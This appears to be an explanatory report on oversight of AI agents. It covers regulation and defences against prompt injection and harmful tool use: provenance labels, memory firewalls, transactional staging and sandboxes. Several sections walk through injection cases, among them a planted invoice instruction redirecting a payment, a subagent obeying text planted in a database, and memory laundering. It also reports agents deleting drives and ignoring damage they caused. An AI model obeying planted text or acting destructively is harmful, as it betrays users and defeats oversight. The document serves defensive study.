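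The EU's AI Act does not specify which of a system's actions need human oversight. Its rule on oversight, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk. Oversight must be in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its output, to disregard, override or reverse that output, and to stop the system safely. A company could try to meet these requirements with a gate on every call, approval for a few actions, or close monitoring and a stop button.

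The Article does require confirmation in one case, when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as an image of their face. The organisation using the system may not act on the match until two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate. The rule applies to what people do as a consequence of the system's output, not to the system's own steps.

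None of this is binding yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) applies Article 14 from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by EU product-safety legislation. Most systems on the market before the date that applies to them will have to comply only if their design changes significantly, but providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

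Singapore's guidance comes closer to naming actions. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from IMDA, the country's regulator for information and media, advises organisations to require human approval at significant checkpoints, "such as high-stakes or irreversible actions". Its criteria for assessing risk cover whether the agent can reach sensitive data or outside systems, whether it can write or only read, and how easily someone could reverse its changes. An action may be hard to reverse because of what it leads to, such as a contract or a sale.

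Under the framework, which actions need approval can depend on how independently the agent works. An agent working closely with a person might need approval before any payment or any write to a database. An agent working more independently might need it only for payments above a set amount or for deleting a database. A payment below that amount could therefore need approval in the first arrangement but not the second, so its consequences alone don't determine whether it is checked.

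IMDA presents a case study of Dayos, which uses an agent to handle its internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, including password resets and access requests, without an engineer, and a reviewer later audits a sample. For another 30%, such as repairing a failed connection between systems, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer must approve it. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes and software releases.

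Dayos reasons that mistakes in the largest group do no lasting damage, because every action in it is reversible. That is doubtful for access requests. If the agent gives the wrong person access to a folder, an auditor can withdraw the permission, but the person may already have read or copied the files.

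## The view that information should be tracked into memory and messages

Supporters of information tracking argue that the harness should record where data came from, because harm often depends on the data's origin and destination, and the text of an action may show neither. Claude Code's classifier, for example, has no record of where the words in a pending chat post came from, so it can recognise an access key only by its appearance.

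Yan and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to pay an invoice to account B, but the invoice contains a planted instruction to pay account C instead. A transfer to C looks like any other payment, and it is an attack only because the account number came from the invoice. The amount also comes from the invoice, but that is fine because the user wanted the agent to read it there. A checker therefore has to know where each part of the call came from.

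A record of where information came from is useful only if it survives every internal step. If the harness drops the record when the agent stores a note or briefs a subagent, later checks can't use it. On this view, the harness has to process notes and messages before they take effect, even if it usually just labels them and lets them through.

### Noninterference

The ideal behind this view is *noninterference*, which Goguen and Meseguer introduced in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). A system protects its secrets in this sense if changing them never changes anything an outsider can observe. Write R(d) for the result of running the system on data d, and ≈ for "the same in everything public". Then, for any d₁ and d₂:

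d₁ ≈ d₂ ⇒ R(d₁) ≈ R(d₂)

A matching condition for trust requires that the agent's consequential actions stay the same when someone replaces the untrusted data with different untrusted data. A successful prompt injection violates this condition.

Few useful agents could meet the full standard of noninterference. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, point out that once an agent had read anything secret, it could hardly use any tool whose effects outsiders can see. Their system, FIDES, enforces a weaker property called explicit secrecy, which compares only runs that take the same steps. Suppose a user tells an agent to email the landlord if the bank balance won't cover the rent. Explicit secrecy allows this, but noninterference forbids it because the email reveals something about the balance even if it contains no figures.

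### How labels combine, and where the harness checks them

A provenance label in these systems usually has two parts. The secrecy part lists who may read the data, and the trust part records whether an outsider could have written it. When an agent combines data, the result takes the stricter value of each part. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, write this rule for reader sets R and trust levels t as:

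(R₁, t₁) ∧ (R₂, t₂) = (R₁ ∩ R₂, min(t₁, t₂))

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example with no attacker. An agent is answering emails for Alex. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures yet, has also emailed Alex. Once the agent has read both emails, anything it writes is restricted to people allowed to read both, which is {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}. The harness therefore requires approval before the agent can reply to Marco.

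The harness compares labels with a policy before each tool call. Costa and colleagues give two basic rules:

- A consequential call may run only if the choice of tool and all its arguments rest on trusted data.
- A call that sends data may run only if everyone who can read the destination may also read the data.

The trust rule stops prompt injection from causing consequential actions, and the secrecy rule limits what an injection or an honest mistake can reveal. Designers can also set the trust rule separately for each argument, as the invoice case requires. They can then require a message's recipient, but not its text, to come from a trusted source.

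### The outage with labels

Suppose that only two engineers may read the application log in the outage described earlier, and that the on-call channel has twelve members.

| Step | Who may read the result | What the harness does |
|---|---|---|
| Read the log | The two engineers | Allows it, and labels the run |
| Send the summary to the engineer | The two engineers | Delivers it, because the engineer is one of them |
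| Store a memory note | The two engineers | Stores the note with its label |
| Brief the subagent | The two engineers | Starts the subagent with the same label |
| Post to the channel | The two engineers | Refuses, or asks a person |

The harness stops the post without recognising the key, so it would still work if the key had an unfamiliar format or the model had reworded the error message. But it would also stop a post containing only "the service is down, we are working on it", because the label now covers everything the agent writes.

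In a real product, whether tracking prevents a leak depends on who set the labels and how. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced an experimental version of FIDES for the company's agent-building toolkit. A developer can restrict a posting tool to public data, and the harness then blocks any post from a run that has read private data, or asks a person to approve it. However, the toolkit treats data from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public, so if nobody had labelled the log reader, the harness would let the agent post the key.

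Microsoft's sample policy for a chat channel could also let the key through. It first allows any call that the agent made in a trusted context. For other calls, it looks up the channel's members and asks the user if some of them aren't permitted to read the text. Costa and colleagues justify exceptions for trusted contexts by assuming that a disclosure is intentional if the run contains no untrusted data. In the outage, a company would probably label its own log as trusted, so the policy could allow the call even though the disclosure is accidental.

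### CaMeL and FIDES

Both systems build on *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023), which proposes using two models. One plans and uses tools but never reads untrusted text, which is left to a second model that has no tools.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), works as follows:

1. The planning model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. It has seen no outside data at this point.
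2. The harness runs the program and stores each tool result as a variable. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which proposes an extension of CaMeL, each variable carries tags for its sources and its permitted readers.
3. When the program needs information from a piece of text, the harness passes the text to the second model and stores the answer as another variable.
4. Before each tool call, the harness checks the tags on the arguments against that tool's policy.

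Text in a document can change a value or determine which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add a step. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this control-flow integrity. But the planner has to anticipate everything before it has seen any data. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation in which CaMeL completed none of the tasks in AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks change as the agent works.

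FIDES lets the agent plan one step at a time. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the run has so far, the harness stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool or have the tool-less model answer a question about it. It can also read the variable, but then the whole run takes on the stricter label.

Suppose a user wants a calendar entry if any of three emails asks for a meeting. The model without tools answers yes or no, and the planner receives only that answer. A second query then puts the meeting details into a variable for the calendar tool. Costa and colleagues would let a policy accept the yes-or-no answer because one bit cannot hold planted instructions. A malicious email could still cause a false "yes".

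Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with OpenAI's GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed without an attack.

| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, label checks | FIDES, label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack (team chat) | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

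Label checks alone made the ordinary agent much less useful, except on travel tasks, where the policy let many tools run on untrusted data. FIDES recovered part of the loss on the other three sets of tasks. A better model would recover more. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Some failures were inevitable because many banking tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the trust rule forbids.

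With label checks on, no attack achieved anything the policy forbade, while 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent without checks. However, Costa and colleagues had labelled as untrusted exactly the data fields where the benchmark plants attacks. The result shows that the harness enforced its labels, but a company would have to work out which data to distrust.

### Labels in messages to subagents

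Protecting each agent separately does not protect a group of them. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL. One queried a database of job applicants, one sent notifications, and one directed the other two. The user asked the system to send a summary of the applicants to Julie on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to send the data to an outside address, and the notification agent obeyed it. That agent's brief included text from the database, but the agent received the brief without labels, as an instruction from its user.

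Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each brief to a subagent into two parts. The subagent's planner reads an instruction that may not depend on any tool's output. Everything else is passed as labelled variables that the planner can't see. The harness rejects any brief that breaks this rule, so a message to a subagent has to pass its own check.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models in 949 attacked runs for each model and setup. On average, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of runs without CaMeL, in 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and in none with multi-CaMeL. Two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, accounted for most of the successes, and no attack on GPT-5.5 succeeded, even without protection. The tests used no secrecy policies, so they didn't measure how well the labels would prevent a leak like the one in the outage.

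On a separate set of 112 industrial tasks, giving each agent CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average. The drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered the rate by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for those two.

### A firewall for memory

*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model can misattribute information when it condenses what an agent has seen into memory notes. A web page recommends a procedure, and the note records it as the user's own workflow. A filter for suspicious text finds nothing because the wording is harmless, but in a later session the agent treats the procedure as something the user wanted. Software that looks for copied text can't trace a reworded note back to the page.

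Their firewall follows a *non-amplification* rule, under which a claim in memory has no more authority than the least authoritative source behind it:

auth(claim) ≤ min auth(sources)

The levels, from lowest to highest, are unknown, external, trusted tool, user history, user-confirmed and system. The harness stores the level in fields that the model can't write, so writing "user-confirmed" in a note doesn't raise its level. Raising it requires a recorded confirmation for the same user, target and kind of action. Before a tool call, the harness finds the memories that support the call's arguments and compares the lowest level among them with the risk of the action.

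| Action | Lowest authority that can support it |
|---|---|
| Reading | External |
| Navigating | User history |
| Outside effects, purchases, changes to credentials | User-confirmed |

In the tests, an agent saved notes from outside material in one task and used them in another. When the model Qwen2.5-14B wrote the notes, 93% of 30 invented attacks succeeded without a defence. The firewall stopped all 30 attacks and allowed all 12 legitimate actions. In a larger test built from 3,680 web pages, a prompt filter let through 61% of the attacks and the firewall let through none.

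These perfect scores follow largely from the set-up, because the firewall checks for a recorded confirmation, which every legitimate high-risk action had and no attack had. The tests with damaged labels are more informative. When 20% of the source records were missing, no attack succeeded, but only 81% of legitimate actions went through. When Xu and colleagues forged 10% of the confirmations, about 9% of attacks succeeded, and when they understated 10% of the risk ratings, about 11% did.

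The firewall's labels cover authority but not who may read the information, so in the outage the firewall would not restrict who could later read the memory note containing the key.

### PerMIT

PerMIT hides the content of untrusted memories from the agent. Only what the user has typed or confirmed counts as trusted, and everything from tools, files and web pages is untrusted. The agent uses its memory through seven fixed operations, including writing, recalling and confirming. If it recalls an untrusted item, it gets a *handle*, a reference it can pass on without seeing the item itself. To read the item or use it with a sensitive tool, the agent has to go through a gate, which shows a person or a checking model the exact text, its source and the user's original instruction.

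Jiang and colleagues prove two theorems about this design:

- **Action integrity.** Every argument that reaches a sensitive tool is either exactly what the user typed or a value that the user confirmed, character for character, for that tool.
- **Reasoning integrity.** Take two runs, ρ₁ and ρ₂, with the same starting state, user input, random choices and schedule, but different untrusted memories. If the gate shows the same things and receives the same decisions in both, the agent behaves identically: D(ρ₁) = D(ρ₂) ⇒ B(ρ₁) = B(ρ₂), where D is the gate's record and B is the agent's behaviour.

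Reasoning integrity is noninterference, except that untrusted memory may influence the agent through the gate. Jiang and colleagues checked the core of both proofs for a single user's memory with Lean 4, a program that verifies each logical step. The theorems assume that the labels are right and that the gate displays items faithfully. They don't cover whether the approver decides well. In the outage, if the chat tool counted as sensitive, the gate would show the approver the log line that the agent wanted to post, but the approver would still have to notice the key.

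The test used Trojan Hippo, a benchmark in which attackers plant an instruction that takes effect in a later session. Against ordinary memory systems without a defence, between 0% and 80% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model and the type of memory. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted all of them. With PerMIT and a model checking each request, no attack succeeded against any of the four models tested. When the gate accepted every request, at most 10% of attacks succeeded, which suggests that most of the protection in this test came from hiding the memories.

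PerMIT scored between 79 and 90 out of 100 for usefulness when each model checked its own requests. The highest score for an ordinary memory system was 99, with GPT-5.4, but 20% of attacks succeeded against that combination.

### Spreading labels, and who may remove them

Within a run, label systems handle paraphrase by assuming that any part of a model's input might have influenced what it writes. The harness therefore gives the output the combined label of everything the model has read, so rewording information doesn't remove its label. However, this means labels can only get stricter during the run. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that once a call fails because the run has too little trust or too few permitted readers, further reading cannot unblock it. A single web page can therefore block an agent from using its consequential tools for the rest of the run.

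The APPA system responds to a blocked call with a list of ways to proceed. The agent might complete a missing step, request approval for that exact call, or run the data through an approved cleaning function. The agent can also avoid the problem by having a temporary copy of itself read the untrusted material. The copy returns only a form with fixed fields, such as a ticket number and a severity level, and the harness discards the copy's transcript. An attacker can still make the copy choose a false severity level, so the company has to decide whether to trust the form.

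On 20 simulated office tasks, agents with APPA completed 87–91% of runs, and no attack succeeded. For one of the three models tested, completion fell to 35% without the list of ways to proceed and to 56.5% without the temporary copies. Kravchenko and colleagues also ran two versions of FIDES, which completed 36–46% of runs. That comparison is weak evidence about FIDES in general, because the FIDES policies left out several rules the tasks depended on.

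All these systems need someone who can make exceptions to the labels, but they differ in how much an exception covers. An approval in APPA covers one exact call and leaves the label in place, so the next call needs its own approval. PerMIT lets the agent reuse a confirmed value with the same tool, even for another purpose. This saves the user from repeated prompts, but a careless confirmation can do more damage.

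### Where tracking stops

Labels don't guarantee the data is correct. Costa and colleagues note that a malicious email can make the model without tools return an empty summary without breaking any rule. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) add that a summary can repeat a planted instruction to the user, who may then carry it out. They also warn about maintenance, because every tool in CaMeL needs its own policy and a large company may have hundreds of tools.

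Programs are harder to track than messages. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out that when a secret determines whether a step runs, skipping the step also reveals something about the secret, but CaMeL adds no label for it. The paper concludes that neither CaMeL nor FIDES gives a sound guarantee for agents that write and run arbitrary code. A coding agent's shell command may combine dozens of files and return one block of text. Unless the harness can track data inside the command, it has to give that text the strictest label of anything the command could have read, or risk a label that is too loose.

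## The view that the whole task should be judged before its effects become final

*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes an agent that has 1,500 euros to book a trip. It books a flight for 900 euros and, at the same time, a hotel for 700. Each booking fits the budget alone, but together they exceed it. The agent cancels the hotel, and the user is left with a flight that the airline won't refund. A gate that kept a running total could have refused the hotel, but by then the flight might already have been final.

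Supporters of this view would let the agent keep working while the harness holds back the agent's effects. Whether an effect is acceptable can depend on everything that led to it and on the effects that accompany it, so they want to check only when all of this is known.

### Transactions

Databases have worked this way for decades. When a bank moves money between two accounts, it subtracts a sum from one and adds it to the other. A crash between the two steps would lose the money, so the database treats both as one *transaction*. It either commits the transaction, which makes both changes permanent, or aborts it, which leaves neither in place.

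*The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) compares a transaction to a contract, which the parties negotiate and then make binding by signing. A transaction must obey the system's rules, happen completely or not at all, and survive later failures once committed.

Computers can't undo some actions, such as dispensing cash or moving an aircraft's wing. Gray's solution is to write these actions down and carry them out only when the transaction commits. After that, the only remedy is a *compensating transaction*, such as paying an underpaid employee the difference.

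### How Cordon handles a task

Cordon, the system that Chen and colleagues built, applies this idea to agents. It sits where the harness carries out tool calls and treats a whole task as one transaction:

1. **Open.** Cordon starts a transaction for the task and attaches every tool call to it. If a tool can't describe what it would change, Cordon rejects the call or records it as a violation.
2. **Record dependencies.** Each tool result gets an identifier. When the agent uses the result in a summary, a command or a message, Cordon records the link.
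3. **Change a copy.** File edits and deletions go to a shadow copy. The agent sees its own changes there, but nobody else does. Commands run in a temporary copy of the working folder, by default without network access.
4. **Hold outward effects.** Messages and requests to other services wait in an outbox, along with their destination, content and origin.
5. **Validate.** Cordon checks the shadow copy, the outbox and the dependencies together. It can ask a person to approve an item, and the approval covers only that action, object and destination, for a limited time.
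6. **Commit or discard.** Cordon either makes the local changes real and releases the approved messages, or throws everything away.

Chen and colleagues state the condition for committing a transaction T as follows:

commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, Cₜ) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D)

Here *E* is the set of outward effects, and *W* and *D* are the local writes and deletions. *Cₜ* combines the user's current intent, the agent's authority and the system's policy. A task can commit only if it satisfies *Cₜ*, all its outward effects are still in the outbox, and Cordon can still undo every local change. Because *Cₜ* describes the moment of commit, it includes instructions that the user gives while the task is running.

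In the outage described earlier, the memory note would be in the shadow copy and the chat post in the outbox. The dependency record would link the log to the summary and the summary to the post. One of Cordon's rules forbids sending anything derived from a secret to an unauthorized destination, so the transaction would fail. Discarding it would remove both the note and the post, so no later session would read the key.

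This depends on Cordon having information that the log contains a secret. Like a system of provenance labels, Cordon could also stop a harmless post based on the same log.

### The argument from partial views

Chen and colleagues argue that existing defences fail because each sees only part of what happened. A gate on tool calls sees the call, and an output filter sees the outgoing text. Write *H* for the full history of a run and π(H) for the part that a given mechanism can see. Suppose that *H* is harmful, *H′* is acceptable, and π(H) = π(H′). The mechanism then can't decide both cases correctly, and the proof takes two lines:

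- The mechanism's decision depends only on what it sees, so it equals d(π(H)) for some function *d*.
- Since π(H) = π(H′), *d* gives the same answer for both histories, and that answer is wrong for one of them.

Deciding at random doesn't help, because the two error rates for this pair always add up to 1. A mechanism that blocks such cases with probability *p* wrongly blocks the acceptable one with probability *p* and allows the harmful one with probability 1 − *p*.

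Suppose two runs during the outage end with the same chat post, which quotes an error line containing a long string of characters. The string is the access key in one run and a harmless request number in the other. A gate that checks only the post has to treat both runs alike, but a gate that also has information from the log about what the string was can tell them apart.

The proof doesn't show how often such pairs occur or whether a mechanism with a complete view would judge well. It also applies to Cordon, which observes only what passes through it.

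The proof also doesn't show that effects have to wait. The checker in *Blocking at the Boundary* reads the earlier record before each consequential action, so it could catch many of the same problems without delaying any effects. Waiting adds evidence that doesn't exist yet when the agent acts. When the agent books the flight, the hotel's price may not be in the record. And after a command has run on a copy, the harness can list the deleted files instead of inferring them from the command's text.

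### How Cordon performed

Chen and colleagues wrote 45 risky workflows by combining nine categories of existing defence, such as sandboxes and output filters, with five kinds of harm, such as mass deletion and leaking a secret. They built adapters that imitate the existing defences. An unprotected agent carried out the harmful action in all 45 workflows. Cordon stopped all 45, while the adapters stopped 14, detected five only afterwards and missed 26.

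In one case, a cleanup command deleted files inside a folder that the agent was allowed to change, which a sandbox would permit. Cordon ran the command on the shadow copy and discarded the deletions because their number exceeded the policy's limit.

Cordon's own developers wrote this test, so it can show that Cordon works on the problems they had in mind and that other defences lack the necessary evidence in some cases, but not how common those cases are. The score of 14 out of 45 is also weak evidence of how any real product would perform, because each adapter faced only the five cases in its own category and a company could use several defences together.

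A more serious gap is that all 45 workflows were harmful, so a system that blocked everything would also have scored 45. A direct test of the argument from partial views would have matched each harmful workflow with an acceptable one that looked the same to the other defences. Chen and colleagues instead checked Cordon on parts of two standard benchmarks. The agent scored 90% on customer-service tasks with Cordon and 87.5% without it, and 100% on command-line tasks either way. Cordon therefore doesn't block everything, but these scores don't show how it treats acceptable tasks that involve secrets or large deletions.

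The table gives the costs on the 45 risky workflows. In the three Cordon rows, a policy approved every request, rejected every request, or approved some and rejected others.

| Setting | Mean time per task | Model calls | Tokens | Approval requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 25.55 s | 162 | 1.89 million | 0 |
| Cordon, all approved | 31.35 s | 119 | 1.36 million | 45 |
| Cordon, all rejected | 23.64 s | 125 | 1.42 million | 36 |
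| Cordon, mixed | 31.12 s | 127 | 1.45 million | 40 |

At most one approval request per task is a light load compared with a prompt for every command. The times include waiting for approval, but a person who read each request carefully would probably add more than the few seconds seen here. Chen and colleagues attribute the savings to harmful runs ending early, so ordinary work would not benefit in the same way.

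Cordon was also good at undoing local changes. In 15 trials where an agent had made a mistake, Cordon restored the files in about four milliseconds, and the task could continue every time. Restoring the files with Git, the usual version-control program, left a median of 73 differences, and none of the tasks could continue. A more thorough Git cleanup worked in 12 of the 15 trials.

### Staging file changes with YoloFS

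Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, apply the same idea to files alone. They collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Of the reports of harm or demonstrated attacks that recorded whether the user could recover, 40% involved permanent loss. Of those that described the agent's reaction, 68% involved an agent that carried on as if nothing was wrong. People mostly report bad cases, so these figures don't show how often agents cause damage.

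YoloFS is a layer of the operating system underneath the programs that the agent runs, so it also catches file changes made by a script or test that the agent started, which a gate on tool calls would miss. YoloFS keeps every change in a staging area until the user has reviewed the net result and committed or discarded it. The agent can't commit or discard changes itself.

YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent what changed, so the agent can go back if something looks wrong. A system described in *Shall We Approve?* (2026) runs each command in a snapshot, then keeps or reverses that command's result.

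Staging can't help when the agent reads a secret, because a read can't be undone. YoloFS therefore requires permission for sensitive reads. By default, it asks the user before a program opens anything in their home directory, and the user can save the answer as a rule for that location.

Zhong and colleagues gave Claude Code 11 tasks in which a routine command had a hidden destructive effect, such as a code formatter that deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, the agent avoided the damage in only one task, where it became suspicious and asked the user. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks. In the other three, it accepted the changes as normal. One of these tasks involved a deployment script that copied the source code elsewhere and then deleted the original folder.

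The real files were safe in all 11 tasks because the changes were still in the staging area. Zhong and colleagues say the user could correct the three accepted changes, but no user reviewed them in the test, and a person might also have accepted them as normal. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so an unexpected deletion was easier to notice than it would be in a large program.

On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it. YoloFS cut the number of times the user had to respond from 0.9 to 0.4 per task. That count leaves out the final review, so YoloFS has moved some of the checking to the end. Codex, which runs commands in a sandbox first, also averaged 0.4.

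Any staging system has to keep its copies out of the agent's reach. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that if the same account controls both the data and the snapshot, the two may disappear together. Git has this weakness, since it stores a project's history in an ordinary folder that the agent can delete. YoloFS rejects attempts by the agent's programs to commit changes or alter the access rules.

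Because YoloFS covers only files, it could hold back the memory note in the outage but not the chat post.

### Tasks that need an outside reply

Gray saw the main difficulty in 1981. He considered a human travel agent who arranges flights, a car and a hotel for a customer. The customer thinks of the trip as a single transaction, but each airline or hotel regards its own booking as complete. The travel agent can cancel a booking but can't abort it, and Gray wrote that the transaction concept "crumbles under this example".

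An AI agent that negotiates is in the same position. As Trofimov and Novikov point out, it can't learn how the other side will react to an offer without sending one. If the offer stays in an outbox until the task ends, the agent can't finish the task.

The classic reply is to hold back less of the task at a time. In *Sagas*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a series of short ones. If the series can't finish, the system runs compensating transactions to amend what it has already done.

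*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that undoes some actions if a later step fails and holds others in an outbox. When an agent books a hotel that it can cancel later, the harness sends the request at once and the agent gets the real confirmation. When the agent sends an email, the harness holds it and tells the agent that it hasn't been sent yet. If a later step fails, the harness cancels the booking and deletes the email.

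Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with 500 emails that should not have gone out, for example because another step in the task had failed. Atomix sent none of them, while a system that relied on compensation alone sent 400. Atomix also delivered all 500 legitimate emails. Two older methods did equally well, but they needed more code for each tool.

The result depends on each tool being classified correctly. When Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately put email in the wrong class, 300 of the 500 unwanted messages went out. Tool makers rarely supply the information needed to classify their tools. Trofimov and Novikov examined 98,291 tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The standard lets a maker mark a tool as destructive, but its labels have no place to state whether or how an action can be cancelled.

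Compensation also has limits that better labels wouldn't remove. Cancelling may cost a fee, and withdrawing an offer doesn't help a supplier who has already acted on it. According to *Revisable by Design* (2026), designers can reduce such losses only by changing the tools or postponing irreversible steps.

Some services make this easier by offering price quotes or temporary reservations, though negotiation usually has nothing similar. With temporary reservations, the agent in the opening example could hold both the flight and the hotel, see that the total is 1,600 euros, and let both lapse.

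### Effects that cannot wait

During an outage, holding back an agent's effects until the task is over would defeat the purpose of the task. The on-call team needs updates while the service is still down, and a repair made only in a shadow copy doesn't restore the service.

Designers can respond by committing in smaller units. In Atomix, a transaction usually covers one phase of the agent's work, not a single call or an entire long task. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for data-analysis agents, in which each cycle of exploring, executing and validating passes on its results only after validation. The engineer in the outage could approve the first chat post within minutes and the repair later.

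But smaller units bring back the problem of partial views. If the agent books the flight in one phase and the hotel in another, each phase may look affordable even when the total exceeds the budget. Mohammadi and colleagues would put effects in the same transaction whenever one rule applies to all of them. That works for a budget, which the user states in advance. It helps less against harmful combinations that nobody foresaw, and these are a large part of the case for judging whole tasks.

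Even when all the outside effects are ready, the harness can't release them at the same instant. If one payment goes through and the next fails, the harness may be unable to complete the remaining payments or reverse the first. Mohammadi et al. and Trofimov and Novikov both conclude that only cooperation from the outside services would solve this.

If a payment service's reply gets lost, the harness may have no way to determine whether the payment went through. Trying again could pay the bill twice, and requesting a refund could return money that was never paid. Cordon resends such a request only if it has evidence that the earlier attempt did not complete. Otherwise, it keeps a record so that someone can resolve the problem.

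### Large bundles and agents that never finish

A long task can leave hundreds of changes to review at once, and reviewers may not read them. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* examined 230 sets of changes that coding agents had proposed and projects had accepted in May and June 2026, and found no human reviewer on record for 44.3% of them. The sample is small, and the person who gave the agent the task may have read the changes without registering as a reviewer, but a final review is still a weak safeguard if people can skip it.

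Defenders reply that the bundle is smaller than the run that produced it. YoloFS shows only the net changes, so a file that the agent created and then deleted doesn't appear. Cordon applies its rules automatically and refers only the flagged items to a person. People may also examine a whole more carefully than its parts. Hyrax reports Anthropic data showing that Claude Code users approve nearly all permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. However, a plan is much shorter than a finished bundle.

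Some agents never finish, so they have no final review. An agent that looks after an inbox may run for months, and its effects can't wait that long. The longer a change waits, the more likely someone else is to have edited the same file or taken the last hotel room. Atomix aborts a transaction if something it relied on has changed, so a long transaction on busy data could fail repeatedly. For transactions that last days or weeks, Gray was willing to let others see changes before they were final, which gives up part of the protection.

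Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by tying a transaction to a task rather than to the agent's lifetime. A new task, or a change in the agent's authority, starts a new transaction, so each email in the inbox could have its own transaction.

Memory can carry a problem from one transaction into the next. Suppose Cordon misses the key in the outage and commits the memory note. If a later session posts the note, the new transaction starts from the note rather than the log, and a check can trace the key to its source only if the dependency record was kept with the note. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, recommends linking every outside effect to the records that justified it, so that if a record is later found to be wrong, someone can find the effects that need correcting. Few systems could act on that information automatically, as only 27 of the 435 works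 in the survey offer any way to roll back changes.

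## The view that limits on access and spending matter more than checks on outputs

A gate, a provenance label or a transaction works only on the outputs someone has thought to cover, and supporters of this view doubt that anyone can list them all. An agent can affect the world through files, messages and payments, but also through the web addresses it requests, the load it puts on a shared machine and the bill it runs up. Supporters would therefore set limits before the run on what the agent can reach, which credentials it can use and how much it can spend. If the agent has no route to the customer database, nobody has to judge whether a particular command would damage it.

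A limit on access or spending applies whether the agent has made a mistake, followed planted text or pursued some goal of its own. It can also cover programs that the agent writes and starts, which a gate on tool calls would miss. The limit also lets the overseer calculate a worst case. If a refund agent can pay up to 5,000 rupees per refund and make 20 refunds a day, it can't pay out more than 100,000 rupees a day, however badly the model behaves. The overseer can't calculate a similar figure for a monitor without knowing its miss rate.

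### Sandboxes, network lists, credentials and quotas

Many agents start with few such limits. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, took 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks and looked for counterparts in coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. They judged that 11 worked essentially the same way and 65 were missing. By default, the model's output runs with the full authority of the person who started the agent. The count is rough because 84 of the verdicts rest on analysis of documentation and design, and experiments tested only 25 of the mechanisms.

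In the same audit, host sandboxes were among the few defences that met all three of Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor. *Bounded Loops* (2026) mentions an agent that set out to clear a project's cache and removed an entire drive. A sandbox that exposed only the project folder would have confined the damage to that folder, but the agent could still have deleted the project, since it needed access to it to work. Sandboxes also don't change permissions inside the agent, where a subagent inherits those of its parent.

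A network allowlist restricts programs to approved destinations. In the outage described earlier, it would stop the agent from sending the access key to an unknown server. But the chat provider would have to be on the list, so the post containing the key would still go through.

Short-lived credentials limit how long access lasts, and designers usually also restrict them to one job. If the key in the log had expired after 15 minutes, a later session that found it in memory couldn't have used it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list over-broad credentials as a typical precondition for attacks that come through cloud services and can spread to other systems or run up bills. A short lifetime doesn't help much against a command that takes a second, such as the one that erased SaaStr's live database. A credential that worked only on a test copy would have prevented that loss.

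A quota caps an amount, such as calls made, money spent or computing time used. Li and colleagues listed six resource-accounting protections and found no counterpart to any of them in agents. That slightly understates what Claude Code has, since it offers optional caps on rounds and spending. A quota can't distinguish good actions from bad ones, and a very harmful action may use almost none of the quota.

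### The confinement problem

The question of whether limits can contain an untrusted program is more than fifty years old. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data. The customer can stop the program from reading anything else, but the program might still leak the data to its owner. Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three groups:

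- *Storage channels* are files and other stores that the program can write and someone else can read, at once or later.
- *Legitimate channels* carry something that has to leave anyway, such as the bill. Its owner must get a copy, and the program could encode data in the amounts.
- *Covert channels* were never intended to carry information. A program can vary how heavily it uses the machine, for example, and another program can observe the effect on performance.
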